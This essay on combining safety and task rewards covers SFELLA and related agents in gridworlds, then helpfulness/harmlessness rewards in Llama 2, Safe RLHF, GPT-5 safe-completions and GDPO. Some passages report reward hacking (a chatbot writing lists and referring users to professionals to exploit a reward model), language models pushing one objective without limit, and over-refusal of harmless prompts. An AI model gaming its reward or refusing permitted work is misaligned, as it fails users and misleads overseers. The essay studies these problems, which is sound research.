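In Sokoban, multiplying the safety objective by ten fully corrected SFELLA's behaviour and raised its score from 4.36 to 40. Dividing the safety objective by ten lowered every agent's score to −4, whichever rule the agent used.

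Changing the task unit hardly matters to SFELLA when task values are large and positive, because ln(cx) equals ln c + ln x and the same ln c is added to every option. Multiplying a task value of 25 by 100 raises the safety loss it can offset only from 1.45 to 2.18, whereas with a plain sum that loss would rise from 25 to 2,500. Changing the safety unit has a much larger effect. The penalty for displacing a box is 1.72 on the original scale, about 22,000 when the safety reward is ten times larger, and about 0.11 when it is ten times smaller.

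That last number lets us predict when SFELLA will start taking the shortcut. The shortcut's advantage on the task is worth ln 47 − ln 41, or 0.14, in Sokoban and 0.04 in Doors. SFELLA should therefore switch to the shortcut once the safety scale falls below about 0.13 of the original in Sokoban and about 0.04 in Doors. The trained agents matched this prediction. With safety at a tenth of its original scale, they took the shortcut in Sokoban but still closed the doors in Doors. At a hundredth, they also left the doors open.

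Smith and colleagues predicted before the experiment (Hypothesis 3) that SFELLA would cope better than the threshold agent with a large change in the safety scale. In the abstract they credit SFELLA with "relative robustness improvements against changes in objective scale", but in the results section they call the support for the hypothesis mixed, and in the discussion they write that "our finding was contrary to Hypothesis 3". They had been more confident in the earlier workshop paper, where they described SFELLA as robust to changes in incentives in ways that the threshold method was not.

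In training, SFELLA scored significantly better than the threshold agent in 16 of the 32 rescaled cases, significantly worse in 7, and not significantly different in 9. Most of the wins came in cases where the task objective was rescaled. The hypothesis concerns the 16 cases where the safety objective was rescaled, and in those SFELLA won 6 and lost 2, although the article's text gives it 5 wins. The plain sum, which has no loss aversion, did as well as SFELLA against the threshold agent in those 16 cases, with 7 wins and 1 loss. The experimenters had tuned the agent's threshold to the original scale and did not adjust it after rescaling.

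Counting wins also ignores their size. SFELLA won one Sokoban case by 10.86 to 10.77 but lost two others by more than 21 points each. Its total over the 32 cases was about 18 points lower than the threshold agent's. Those scores are from during learning. After training, SFELLA was more than a point ahead in two cases and more than a point behind in six, with little or no difference in the other 24. The evidence supports the claim that SFELLA often learns faster, but not that it tolerates a wrong scale better.

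The hidden score also puts safety and the task on a common scale, which the experimenters set by hand. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), a preprint that covers an additional experiment, describes this scale as an arbitrary weighting that makes one unit of safety worth 10 to 50 units of the task, depending on the world. A designer who knew this weighting could use it directly in a weighted sum. The curves are for designers who don't know it, but the experimenters had to set it before they could judge which curve worked best.

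### Curving each reward instead of the total

In the experiments above, the agents learned the two values separately and applied the curve only when choosing an action. In the preprint's additional experiment, they applied the curve to each reward as it arrived. With this change, SFELLA lost its lead in BreakableBottles and did much worse than the threshold agent in Doors.

Smith and colleagues expected the two methods to reach the same result eventually and differ only in how fast they learn. This holds when an action leads to a single reward, but generally not when it leads to a series of them. For example, ten steps with a reward of −1 each are worth about −22,000 if the agent adds the rewards before applying the curve, and −17.2 if it applies the curve to each step.

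Transforming each reward also undermines the safety score's main advantage, which is that an agent can regain what it lost by undoing its changes. Opening the first door loses the agent 1.72 after the transform, but closing it regains only ln 2, or 0.69. An agent that closes each door before opening the next loses 2.05 on safety in total. An agent that leaves both open loses only 1.72, because the safety reward doesn't change when the second door opens. It also saves two steps, which gains it another 3.4. The agent therefore scores higher by leaving the doors open, which may well be why SFELLA failed there.

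### Rounding the values

Smith and colleagues tested whether SFELLA learned quickly because its curve is smooth. They rounded one objective's values to multiples of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 before applying the curve, and expected coarser rounding to make the agent behave more like the threshold agent.

In BreakableBottles, rounding safety values to the nearest 1 lowered SFELLA's training score from 6.61 to 4.08, and rounding them to the nearest 100 lowered it to 1.39. Rounding task values to the nearest 1 barely changed the score, but rounding them to the nearest 100 lowered it to −40.38, well below the threshold agent's 1.82. In UnbreakableBottles, coarser safety values raised the score slightly, from 27.94 to 28.77.

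They think the decline confirms the hypothesis. But rounding also destroys information. Two delivered bottles bring 50 points minus the penalty for the steps, which rounds to zero on a scale of hundreds, so the rounded values give the agent no reason to deliver them. Since small jumps in the task values did almost no harm, the loss of information seems to explain the decline better than the jumps do.

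### Food, drink and gold

In a further test, agents had to maintain several resources in a small world that never ended. Each step on the food tile added 0.1 food and used 0.09 drink, while each step on the drink tile added 0.02 drink and used 0.018 food. Each step on a gap tile between them used 0.001 of both. To break even, an agent has to take roughly five steps on the drink tile for every step on the food tile.

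Agents trained on a plain sum settled on one resource and let the other run down. The MORE and SFELLA agents balanced the two, taking about 5.3 drinking steps per eating step, and had small surpluses of both over the last 5,000 of 20,000 steps.

Smith and colleagues then added a gold tile. Each step there brought 0.1 gold and used up 0.018 food and 0.09 drink, and gold never ran down. They expected SFELLA to collect more gold than MORE, but at this value both agents visited the tile on only about 4 steps in 5,000. SFELLA collected more food, about 0.6 units over the 5,000 steps compared with 0.2 for MORE, which spent a larger share of its time crossing the gap. They compare this to the time lost in switching between jobs, because MORE acted to keep the resources level at every moment, while SFELLA allowed a temporary imbalance and reached a fairer result over time.

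Next they repeatedly doubled the value of a step on the gold tile, up to 1.6. MORE's visits rose at first, peaked when a step was worth between 0.2 and 0.4, and then fell. This follows from the ceiling on MORE's curve. With ELA, which ranks options as MORE does, the first 1.6 units of gold are worth 0.80 and the next 1.6 only 0.16. With SFELLA they are worth 0.96 and 0.48. As the tile gets richer, MORE needs fewer visits before additional gold is worth almost nothing to it, while each visit still means less food and drink.

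At the highest value, SFELLA visited the gold tile on 258 of the last 5,000 steps and MORE on 40. That comes to about 413 units of gold for SFELLA and 64 for MORE. (The article gives 413.4 as the difference between them, but 258.4 visits at 1.6 each make it SFELLA's total.)

SFELLA gained gold by running a loss on food and drink, which averaged about −2 per thousand steps according to the article. Smith and colleagues regard this as a small sacrifice, but that depends on what the numbers represent. If the agent needs food and drink to stay alive, even a slow permanent deficit eventually kills it, however much gold it collects. The exponential penalty could not prevent this deficit because the agents' record of past rewards faded by 1% per step. A steady loss of 2 per thousand steps therefore never adds up to more than about 0.2 in that record, and at −0.2 the penalty curve is still almost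 straight.

Raising the value of gold is the same operation as rescaling the task rewards in the gridworlds, but the experimenters wanted behaviour to stay the same in the gridworlds and counted a change as a success with gold. The workshop paper notes that multiplying a reward could represent a change in the environment as well as a change in how the agent evaluates it. If gold really becomes sixteen times more valuable, the agent should probably collect more, but if someone merely records it in units one-sixteenth the size, the agent should behave as before. The rewards are identical in both cases, so no curve can produce the right behaviour in both. Smith and colleagues seem to accept this in the journal article, suggesting that SFELLA's advantage may lie in situations where an agent ought to react to unusually large rewards or penalties.

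### A calibration that nobody ran

Smith and colleagues had designed SFELLA for values that mostly lie between −3 and 3, but task values in the gridworlds reached the forties. For future work, they proposed setting each objective's scaling factor $c_i$, which the experiments had left at 1:

$$\sum_i f(c_i x_i).$$

They suggest choosing each factor so that the objective's values lie at an average distance of 1 from zero. Subtracting the mean first, as statisticians normally do, would move the zero point. If the average was 43, a task value of 40 would become a loss, and the agent could no longer compare an action with doing nothing.

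They also propose letting the agent learn the factors and adjust them as it goes, but this could make rare accidents deter the agent more as its behaviour improves. Suppose an agent displaces a box in half of its runs, and each displacement scores −1. The average distance from zero is 0.5, so the factor is 2 and the score for a displaced box becomes 1 − e², or about −6.4. If the agent improves until it displaces a box in one run out of twenty, the factor rises to 20 and the penalty for a displaced box rises to about 485 million. Meanwhile, an agent that does ten points of harm in every run gets a factor of 0.1 and a penalty of 1.72, the same penalty as an agent that does one point of harm in every run. Range normalisation had a similar flaw in the delivery robot example, where a reckless fourth policy made the differences in safety between the other policies look small.

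A designer could avoid this by fixing the factors in advance from something other than the agent's own record. Smith and colleagues mention earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues that used the penalty for some mild action as the unit. For the sweeping robot, the mild action might be nudging a chair. The unit then stays the same however the robot behaves, but someone still has to decide how many square metres of clean floor a nudged chair is worth.

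In their essay on multi-objective learning, Smith and colleagues list calibration among the unsolved problems and credit Turner's work and Vamplew's with some progress on it.

### More objectives, and the agent nobody tested

With more objectives, an agent is more likely to find that every action harms something. If an action has a 10% chance of harming each objective, independently of the others, it leaves two objectives unharmed 81% of the time but thirty objectives unharmed only 4% of the time. Under strict maximin, an action that harms any objective scores below doing nothing, so the agent hardly ever acts. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis, and in the workshop paper they argue that a soft rule might allow more action without much more risk.

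SFELLA does allow more. Suppose an action gains half a point on each of 29 objectives and loses one point on the thirtieth. The gains are worth 11.8 and the loss counts for 1.7, so the agent acts. If the loss is 3 points, it counts for 19.1 and the agent refuses, but 48 such gains would outweigh even that loss. A designer who splits one objective into several near-copies therefore makes serious harm to another objective easier to justify, although nothing in the world has changed. The number of objectives affects the trade-off under a soft rule, whereas copies of an objective make no difference under maximin.

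Smith and colleagues propose that a stuck agent ask a person for help. It would ask when the curve rules out an action that a plain sum would have chosen and no other usable plan is left. It would not need to ask when both rules lead to the same choice, even if that choice is to do nothing. However, a plain sum depends on the units too. If the safety scores are large enough, the sum also rules out every action, and the agent stays idle without asking anyone.

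Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas present their curves as soft versions of maximin, but neither the journal article nor the two earlier versions tested an agent that used strict maximin. They compared the curves with a plain sum, MORE and the threshold rule. These experiments therefore don't show what softening the rule improved or made worse.

Judging by the scores, a maximin agent with accurate estimates would probably take the careful route in Sokoban, even on the reduced scales where every tested agent failed. The lower of the safety and task scores is 0 for that route and −1 for the shortcut, and multiplying safety by any positive number keeps the careful route ahead. The same holds for carrying one bottle at a time. But the agent would have no reason to hurry, because any safe run has a lower score of 0 as long as its task score is not negative. In Sokoban it could waste some forty steps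 before the delay reduced its lower score. A leximin agent, which breaks such ties by the higher score, would take the faster of two safe routes.

### Objectives with a target

In every curve so far, more of a good thing is never worse. Many biological needs don't work that way, since a body can be too hot as well as too cold. Such an objective is *homeostatic*, meaning it has a target, called a set-point, and the score falls as the agent moves away from it in either direction.

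*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) describes such an agent. It moves around a grid where several resources are concentrated in different areas, and it has an internal level for each resource, with its own set-point. If it stays where one resource is plentiful, that level approaches its set-point while the others run down, so it has to keep moving. Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, treat curiosity as another objective alongside such needs. Curiosity helps an agent learn, but may lead it to neglect something more urgent, such as keeping itself going.

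Smith and colleagues designed SEBA with homeostatic objectives in mind. It squares the distance from each target, which favours balance because one large shortfall is penalised more than two smaller ones with the same total. An agent that is 4 units short of both food and drink scores −32, while one that is 8 units short of food alone scores −64. Without squaring, both would score −8.

A set-point solves part of the problem of a shared scale. It gives every objective a natural zero point, and SFELLA was most fragile to where the zero point was placed. A set-point also limits how much of one objective an agent will pursue, because an agent with a set-point for gold would stop collecting it once it had enough. MORE's ceiling has a similar effect, except that excess gold does no harm under MORE. But a set-point doesn't determine how to compare the units of different objectives. A designer who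 knows that 37 degrees is the right temperature and 2 litres is the right amount of water still has to decide whether being one degree too hot is worse than being half a litre short.

Roland Pihlakas has since applied the idea to language models. People often assume these are safer than reinforcement learning agents because they predict text instead of persistently maximising a score. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this assumption by having language models control simple simulations over many steps. In some, the model had to use a renewable resource without exhausting it, or keep one or more quantities at their targets. In others, it had to balance objectives that have no upper limit.

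The models sometimes stopped balancing and pushed a single objective without limit, including in tasks where too much of a quantity was as bad as too little. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta compare this to the runaway maximisation that AI safety researchers had long feared from reinforcement learning agents. The comparison is about behaviour and doesn't establish that the models were maximising anything internally. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

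A language model that receives its targets in words is also harder for a designer to adjust than the gridworld agents are. When SFELLA took the shortcut in Sokoban, the experimenters could multiply the safety reward by ten and see the behaviour change. The language model has no separate factor for each objective that a designer could change.

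## Language models scored for helpfulness and harmlessness

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of reinforcement learning for chatbots, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Many developers train one reward model on comparisons of helpfulness, the task objective, and another on comparisons of harmlessness, the safety objective, which gives them separate scores to adjust. An episode is usually a single answer, so they can combine the two scores for each answer or after averaging over many prompts.

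### What a learned score leaves open

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the score. Only the difference matters. As Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out, adding any amount $C(x)$ to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves every prediction unchanged. The comparisons therefore fix no zero point, and the arbitrary amount can differ from prompt to prompt as well as between the two reward models.

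Suppose one answer to a prompt scores 3 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and another scores 1 on both. Maximin selects the second. If the harmlessness model had scored every answer to that prompt 4 points higher, it would fit the annotators' comparisons equally well, but the answers would score (3, 4) and (1, 5), and maximin would select the first. As with the delivery robot, the shift would not change how a weighted sum ranks the answers.

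The unit of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores is less arbitrary than their zero point. On either model, a difference of 2.2 means annotators would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 90% of the time. But this measures how reliably people agree, not how much is at stake. Almost everyone may prefer an answer without spelling mistakes, while annotators may split over two pieces of medical advice, one of which could kill someone. The difference in score would then be larger for the spelling mistakes than for the medical advice. Adding the two scores together therefore treats equally reliable preferences as equally important.

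### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta's report on its 2023 chatbot, *Llama 2* (2023), describes an early attempt to combine two such models. Meta trained them separately because a single model has to learn both which answer is better and which prompts are attempts to elicit something dangerous. Each score is squeezed into a range from 0 to 1, and a rule chooses which of the two to use:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{safety} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_{safety} < 0.15 \\ R_{help} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

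On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. Tagging risky prompts provides a second check, because the safety score is always used for those prompts.

The rule resembles thresholded lexicographic ordering, but it doesn't guarantee that an answer above the threshold beats one below it. For example, on an untagged prompt, an answer that scores 0.05 on helpfulness and 0.16 on safety gets a reward of 0.05. If its safety score falls to 0.14, the rule switches to that score and the reward rises to 0.14. Maximin would give 0.05 in both cases. The switch has the intended effect for a very helpful answer, where the same drop in safety cuts the reward from, say, 0.95 to 0.14.

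Using a fixed cut-off of 0.15 also assumes that this score means the same thing on every prompt, which training on pairs of answers does not ensure. Meta had some evidence that it roughly did, because the reward models' scores agreed well with three annotators' ratings of answers on a seven-point scale.

After the switch, Meta undid the squeezing with the logit function, the inverse of $\sigma$, and then "whitened" the results, which normally means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps the reward in proportion to the KL penalty, another term in the training objective, which grows as the chatbot's answers drift away from those of the original model. Whitening can't put helpfulness and safety on a common scale, because it happens after the rule has chosen between them.

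Meta measured the effect of safety training by varying the safety data from zero to about 100,000 examples while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples. The average safety score rose markedly, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. The chatbot wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. It refused far more often on a set of 210 prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. These tests varied the data but not the switching rule, and the helpfulness and safety scores came from Meta's own reward models. *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in the researcher's newsletter Interconnects, asked what should happen when helpfulness is high and safety is low, or the reverse, and judged that the method "clearly needs a bit of work".

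### Scoring against a reference answer

Wang and colleagues remove the arbitrary zero point by comparing each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. They call an answer good if annotators would prefer it to the reference, so the probability that it is good is $\sigma(r - r_{ref})$. The unknown amount $C(x)$ is part of both scores, so it cancels in the difference.

Their next step is to decide what to do with this probability. Training with a KL penalty of strength $\gamma$ ideally leads to a chatbot that multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by $e^{u/\gamma}$, where $u$ is the reward. Wang and colleagues want a chatbot that samples from the original model's answers on condition that they are good, which means multiplying each probability by the chance that the answer is good. With $\gamma = 1$, the two match if $u$ is the logarithm of that chance. For an answer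 to be good on both objectives, they assume that the verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness are independent once the prompt and answer are given. The two chances then multiply, and their logarithms add:

$$u = \log \sigma(h - h_{ref}) + \log \sigma(s - s_{ref}),$$

where $h$ is the helpfulness score and $s$ the harmlessness score.

The function $\log\sigma$ is nearly linear well below the reference and almost flat well above it. The table shows how this affects the sum for five answers, with each score measured from its reference.

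| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Lower score | Plain sum | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −6 | −6 | −4 | −6.13 |
| 4 | −6 | −6 | −2 | −6.02 |
| 2 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4.15 |
| −6 | −1.5 | −6 | −7.5 | −7.70 |
| −4 | −4 | −4 | −8 | −8.04 |

In the first three rows, one score is far below its reference and the other is above its own. The log-sigmoid sum stays within 0.15 of the lower score. Raising the first answer's helpfulness by two points adds only 0.11 to this sum, while raising its harmlessness by two points adds 1.98. Either change would increase a plain sum by the same amount.

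The log-sigmoid sum no longer resembles maximin when both scores are below their references. Maximin ranks the last answer in the table above the fourth, but the log-sigmoid sum ranks the fourth higher, as a plain sum does. Unlike SFELLA's penalty for falling short, which grows exponentially, the log-sigmoid penalty grows linearly, so a large enough gain on one poor score can always make up for a loss on the other.

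In an example from Wang and colleagues, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, and another has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. The raw score differences add up to 4.4 for both answers, so a plain sum rates them equally. After the transformation, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8.

To test the method, they trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on public comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the original model's median answer on both qualities. The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums at every distance from the original model. Its lead was largest where the chatbot had moved furthest from the original, where it is most likely to exploit flaws in a reward model.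 With raw scores, for example, the chatbot learned to write lists and to tell users to see a professional, and the transformation reduced both behaviors.

The gains at small distances are better evidence for the combining rule, because there is little exploitation to prevent at those distances. Wang and colleagues also found such gains, including when they did no training and picked the best of up to 191 sampled answers. However, their definition of a win favours their method, because it requires beating a reference on both qualities, which the log-sigmoid sum is designed to do and a weighted sum isn't.

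A further test confirms that the reference matters. On the helpfulness task, subtracting a reference from the scores without applying $\log\sigma$ changed nothing, as the theory predicts. Applying $\log\sigma$ to the raw scores, which amounts to using a reference of 0 for every prompt, did worse than using them unchanged.

In this method, the choice of references puts the two objectives on a shared scale. Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as references when they trained for harmlessness alone, so a good answer was one at least as harmless as a refusal. For the combined objective, they instead used the original model's median harmlessness on each prompt. If most of the model's answers to a prompt are harmful, the median one is too, so an answer can be less harmful than the median and still be harmful.

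The reference for helpfulness was the median when picking from samples and the 75th percentile in training. The training reference was higher because the best weighted sum in training had given helpfulness a weight of 0.6. Raising the reference has a similar effect to increasing the weight, since it keeps the helpfulness score on the steep part of the curve for longer. The scale therefore came partly from tuning the weighted sum that the method was meant to replace.

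### A cost that is zero at the edge of safety

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

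The harmlessness data train a *cost model*, which gives more harmful answers a higher score $C$. Training treats each safe or unsafe label as an additional comparison, between the answer and an imaginary answer on the safety boundary, whose cost is 0. This gives zero a meaning that comparisons between real answers alone could not provide: for any prompt, a positive cost means that annotators would probably call the answer unsafe.

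With that zero point, the designers can set a limit on cost instead of weighing it against helpfulness:

$$\max_\pi \; E[R] \quad \text{such that} \quad E[C] + d \le 0,$$

where $R$ is the helpfulness score and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. During training, the language model maximises $R - \lambda C$. The weight $\lambda$ rises and falls with the average cost, like the constraint weights in constrained maximin. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, the update adds a multiple of the excess cost to the logarithm of $\lambda$, so the weight can never become negative.

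Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, and repeated the whole process three times, collecting new prompts and comparisons each time. On their test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. They also rated the chatbots with Elo scores, which chess uses to turn wins and losses into ratings. By human judgement, the final model gained 364 points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gains correspond to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Improving on both objectives at once is easier when starting from a chatbot as weak as Alpaca than from one that is already good.

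In the more direct test of the adjustable weight, Dai and colleagues compared it with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 5 or more and of 0.5 or less each sacrificed one objective, while weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. In theory, if the objective includes a KL penalty, a fixed weight equal to the final value of $\lambda$ leads to the same optimal chatbot. The advantage of adjusting the weight would then be that it finds this value and changes the course of training. A fixed weight between those tested might have done as well as Safe RLHF.

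The limit applies to the average cost across answers, just as the delivery robot's limit applied to its average gap from pedestrians. One answer with a cost of 6 is acceptable if three others have a cost of −2. Dai and colleagues first aimed to keep the cost of every answer at 0 or below, but ordinary reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors. One replaces the average limit with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and another replaces it with a condition on the whole distribution of costs. That paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged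 and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI took a different approach for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace training that taught a chatbot either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. In their example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a question about the current and wiring needed to ignite a firework from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same question.

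In the new method, called safe-completion training, the reward is a product of two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's written policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and a value in between for a borderline one. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score $h$ either by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. If only doing what the user asked counted as helpful, no response to a dangerous request would earn the chatbot a reward.

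Both scores have a meaningful zero here because graders apply a rubric to single answers. The Nash product requires this, and the delivery robot example lacked it. The meaning of the values between zero and one still matters, however. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as making answers as helpful as possible while "strictly adhering" to the safety policy, but multiplying the scores lets greater helpfulness make up for some loss of safety. A fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.5 earns 0.5, while a borderline answer with a safety score of 0.6 and a helpfulness of 0.9 earns 0.54. If the graders had given the borderline answer 0.3 for safety, it would have earned 0.27, less than the fully safe answer.

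The product also gives the higher of the two scores more weight than maximin does. An answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety earns 0.40, while one that scores 0.6 on both earns 0.36. Maximin would rank the second answer higher, because its lower score is 0.6 rather than 0.4. The product gives 0 to both a useless but harmless answer and a disastrous one. The log-sigmoid sum is the logarithm of a similar product. It keeps falling as either factor approaches 0, so it can penalise a very harmful answer far more than a slightly harmful one.

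OpenAI first compared two models that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. An automatic grader scored their answers to about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored over 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think those failures were mostly minor.

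Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy then judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The second pair in the table are released models that differ in many other ways.

| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Safe completions v. refusal training | 90% v. 87% | 53% v. 30% |
| GPT-5 Thinking v. o3 | 90% v. 85% | 56% v. 32% |

Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

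Safe-completion training changed both the reward and the example answers the models learned from, so these results support the method as a whole. They do not show that multiplying the two scores works better than taking their minimum or a weighted sum.

### Adding the rewards before or after normalising them

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

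*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that when developers add several rewards together before normalizing them, the training signal for success on two objectives can be no stronger than for success on one. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71.

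GDPO normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results:

$$A = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}.$$

The answer that earns both rewards then gets an advantage of 1.41, and the answer that earns one still gets 0.71. A final step rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts so the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

The order matters even more when the rewards have different ranges. In this invented group of four answers, helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and harmlessness is 0 or 1.

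| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 5 | 1 | −0.24 | 0.48 |
| C | 3 | 1 | −1.20 | −0.30 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.48 |

If the developers add the rewards before normalising, training encourages both harmful answers and discourages both harmless ones, because harmlessness varies too little to affect the totals much. If they normalise each reward before adding, B, which is harmless and fairly helpful, gets the highest advantage. *Decomposer* (2026) gives the same reason for using GDPO to train a model that turns musical scores into programs: a reward that varies a lot can dominate a sum even if the designer meant the others to count.

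Normalising each reward separately doesn't always recover the learning signal lost by adding the rewards first. Liu and colleagues mention a group of three answers with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one objective and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each answer's rewards total 1, so GRPO provides no learning signal from the group. With GDPO, the two sets of normalised scores are equal and opposite, so they also cancel if the objectives have equal weights. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, which is true of each reward separately but not of their equally weighted sum.

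### A common spread without a common meaning

Suppose instead that all four answers in the table are almost perfectly safe, with harmlessness scores of 0.98 in place of 0 and 0.99 in place of 1. The last column stays the same, because normalisation makes a difference of 0.01 between two safe answers count as much as the difference between a safe answer and a disastrous one. If all four answers are disastrous, harmlessness doesn't vary, so it contributes nothing and the most helpful answer gets the highest advantage.

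The penalty for a harmful answer also depends on how many other answers in its group are harmful. If one answer in a group of 16 is harmful, it gets −3.75 for harmlessness. If eight are harmful, each gets only −0.97. A model that often gives harmful answers is therefore penalised less for each one than a model that rarely does. The rescaling across the batch can't correct this, because it happens after the algorithm has added the rewards.

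So normalising gives the rewards a common spread, but it doesn't establish that a typical difference in helpfulness matters as much as a typical difference in harmlessness. The weights $w_k$ now set how much one standard deviation of each reward counts relative to the others. Those standard deviations are measured over the model's current answers, so the meaning of the weights shifts as the model changes. Range normalisation similarly made the delivery robot's scale depend on the other available policies. A common spread is still useful for training because it prevents the problem with units shown in the table, but developers have to determine the relative importance of the rewards some other way.

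Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on using software tools, mathematics and programming, but not on safety. A small Qwen model trained to use tools averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and followed the required format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. In mathematics, the two rewards were for a correct answer and for staying under 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a small DeepSeek model reached 29.4% accuracy with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mainly avoided the loss of accuracy that GRPO caused.

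In their experiments, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a larger DeepSeek model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Brevity is much easier to learn than correctness, so the model learned it first almost regardless of the weight. Likewise, a developer who gives harmlessness a small weight might still get a chatbot that refuses too much, because refusing is easy to learn.

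Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on the AIME problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The change also made the effect of the weights more predictable. A version for safety would count helpfulness only if the answer's harmlessness score reached a threshold. Setting this threshold, like setting the one for the gridworld agents, requires a judgement about how much safety is enough.

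### Restraining the strongest reward

In *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restrain the strongest objective instead of giving priority to the weakest. Their model picks out technical terms on an online shop's product pages and explains them. Its rewards include completeness, accuracy and coverage, as well as clicks and likes from shoppers. They observe that one reward often keeps rising late in training while others fall, and argue that GDPO only partly prevents this because it acts only where the rewards are combined.

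The method works on gradients, the directions in which each reward would push the model's parameters. It ranks the objectives by priority, with basic quality first, and removes from each gradient any overlap with the gradients of higher-ranked objectives. To limit the size of updates, it adds instructions to the prompt that stress completeness, accuracy or coverage, and records the resulting gradients. These set a minimum and maximum along each direction, and the algorithm keeps each update within that range.

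On the shop's data, the method reached 94.1% completeness, about 6 points more than GDPO, and was slightly more accurate. None of the objectives concerned safety. A version for chatbots could put harmlessness first in the order, so that training for helpfulness could not directly undo it. The two objectives wouldn't need a common unit, but safety would have nearly absolute priority, at least for small updates.

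### Several reward models for one quality

Taking the minimum is easier to defend when all the scores estimate the same thing. Developers can train several reward models on the same helpfulness comparisons, starting each from different random parameters, and give every answer the lowest of their scores. If one model rates an answer much higher than the others do, the answer probably exploits a flaw in that model.

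Suppose three models score a sound answer 2.0, 1.8 and 2.1. They score a second answer, which exploits a flaw in the first model, 5.0, 0.4 and 0.6. Ranking by average narrowly favors the second answer, 2.0 to 1.97, while ranking by minimum clearly favors the sound answer, 1.8 to 0.4.

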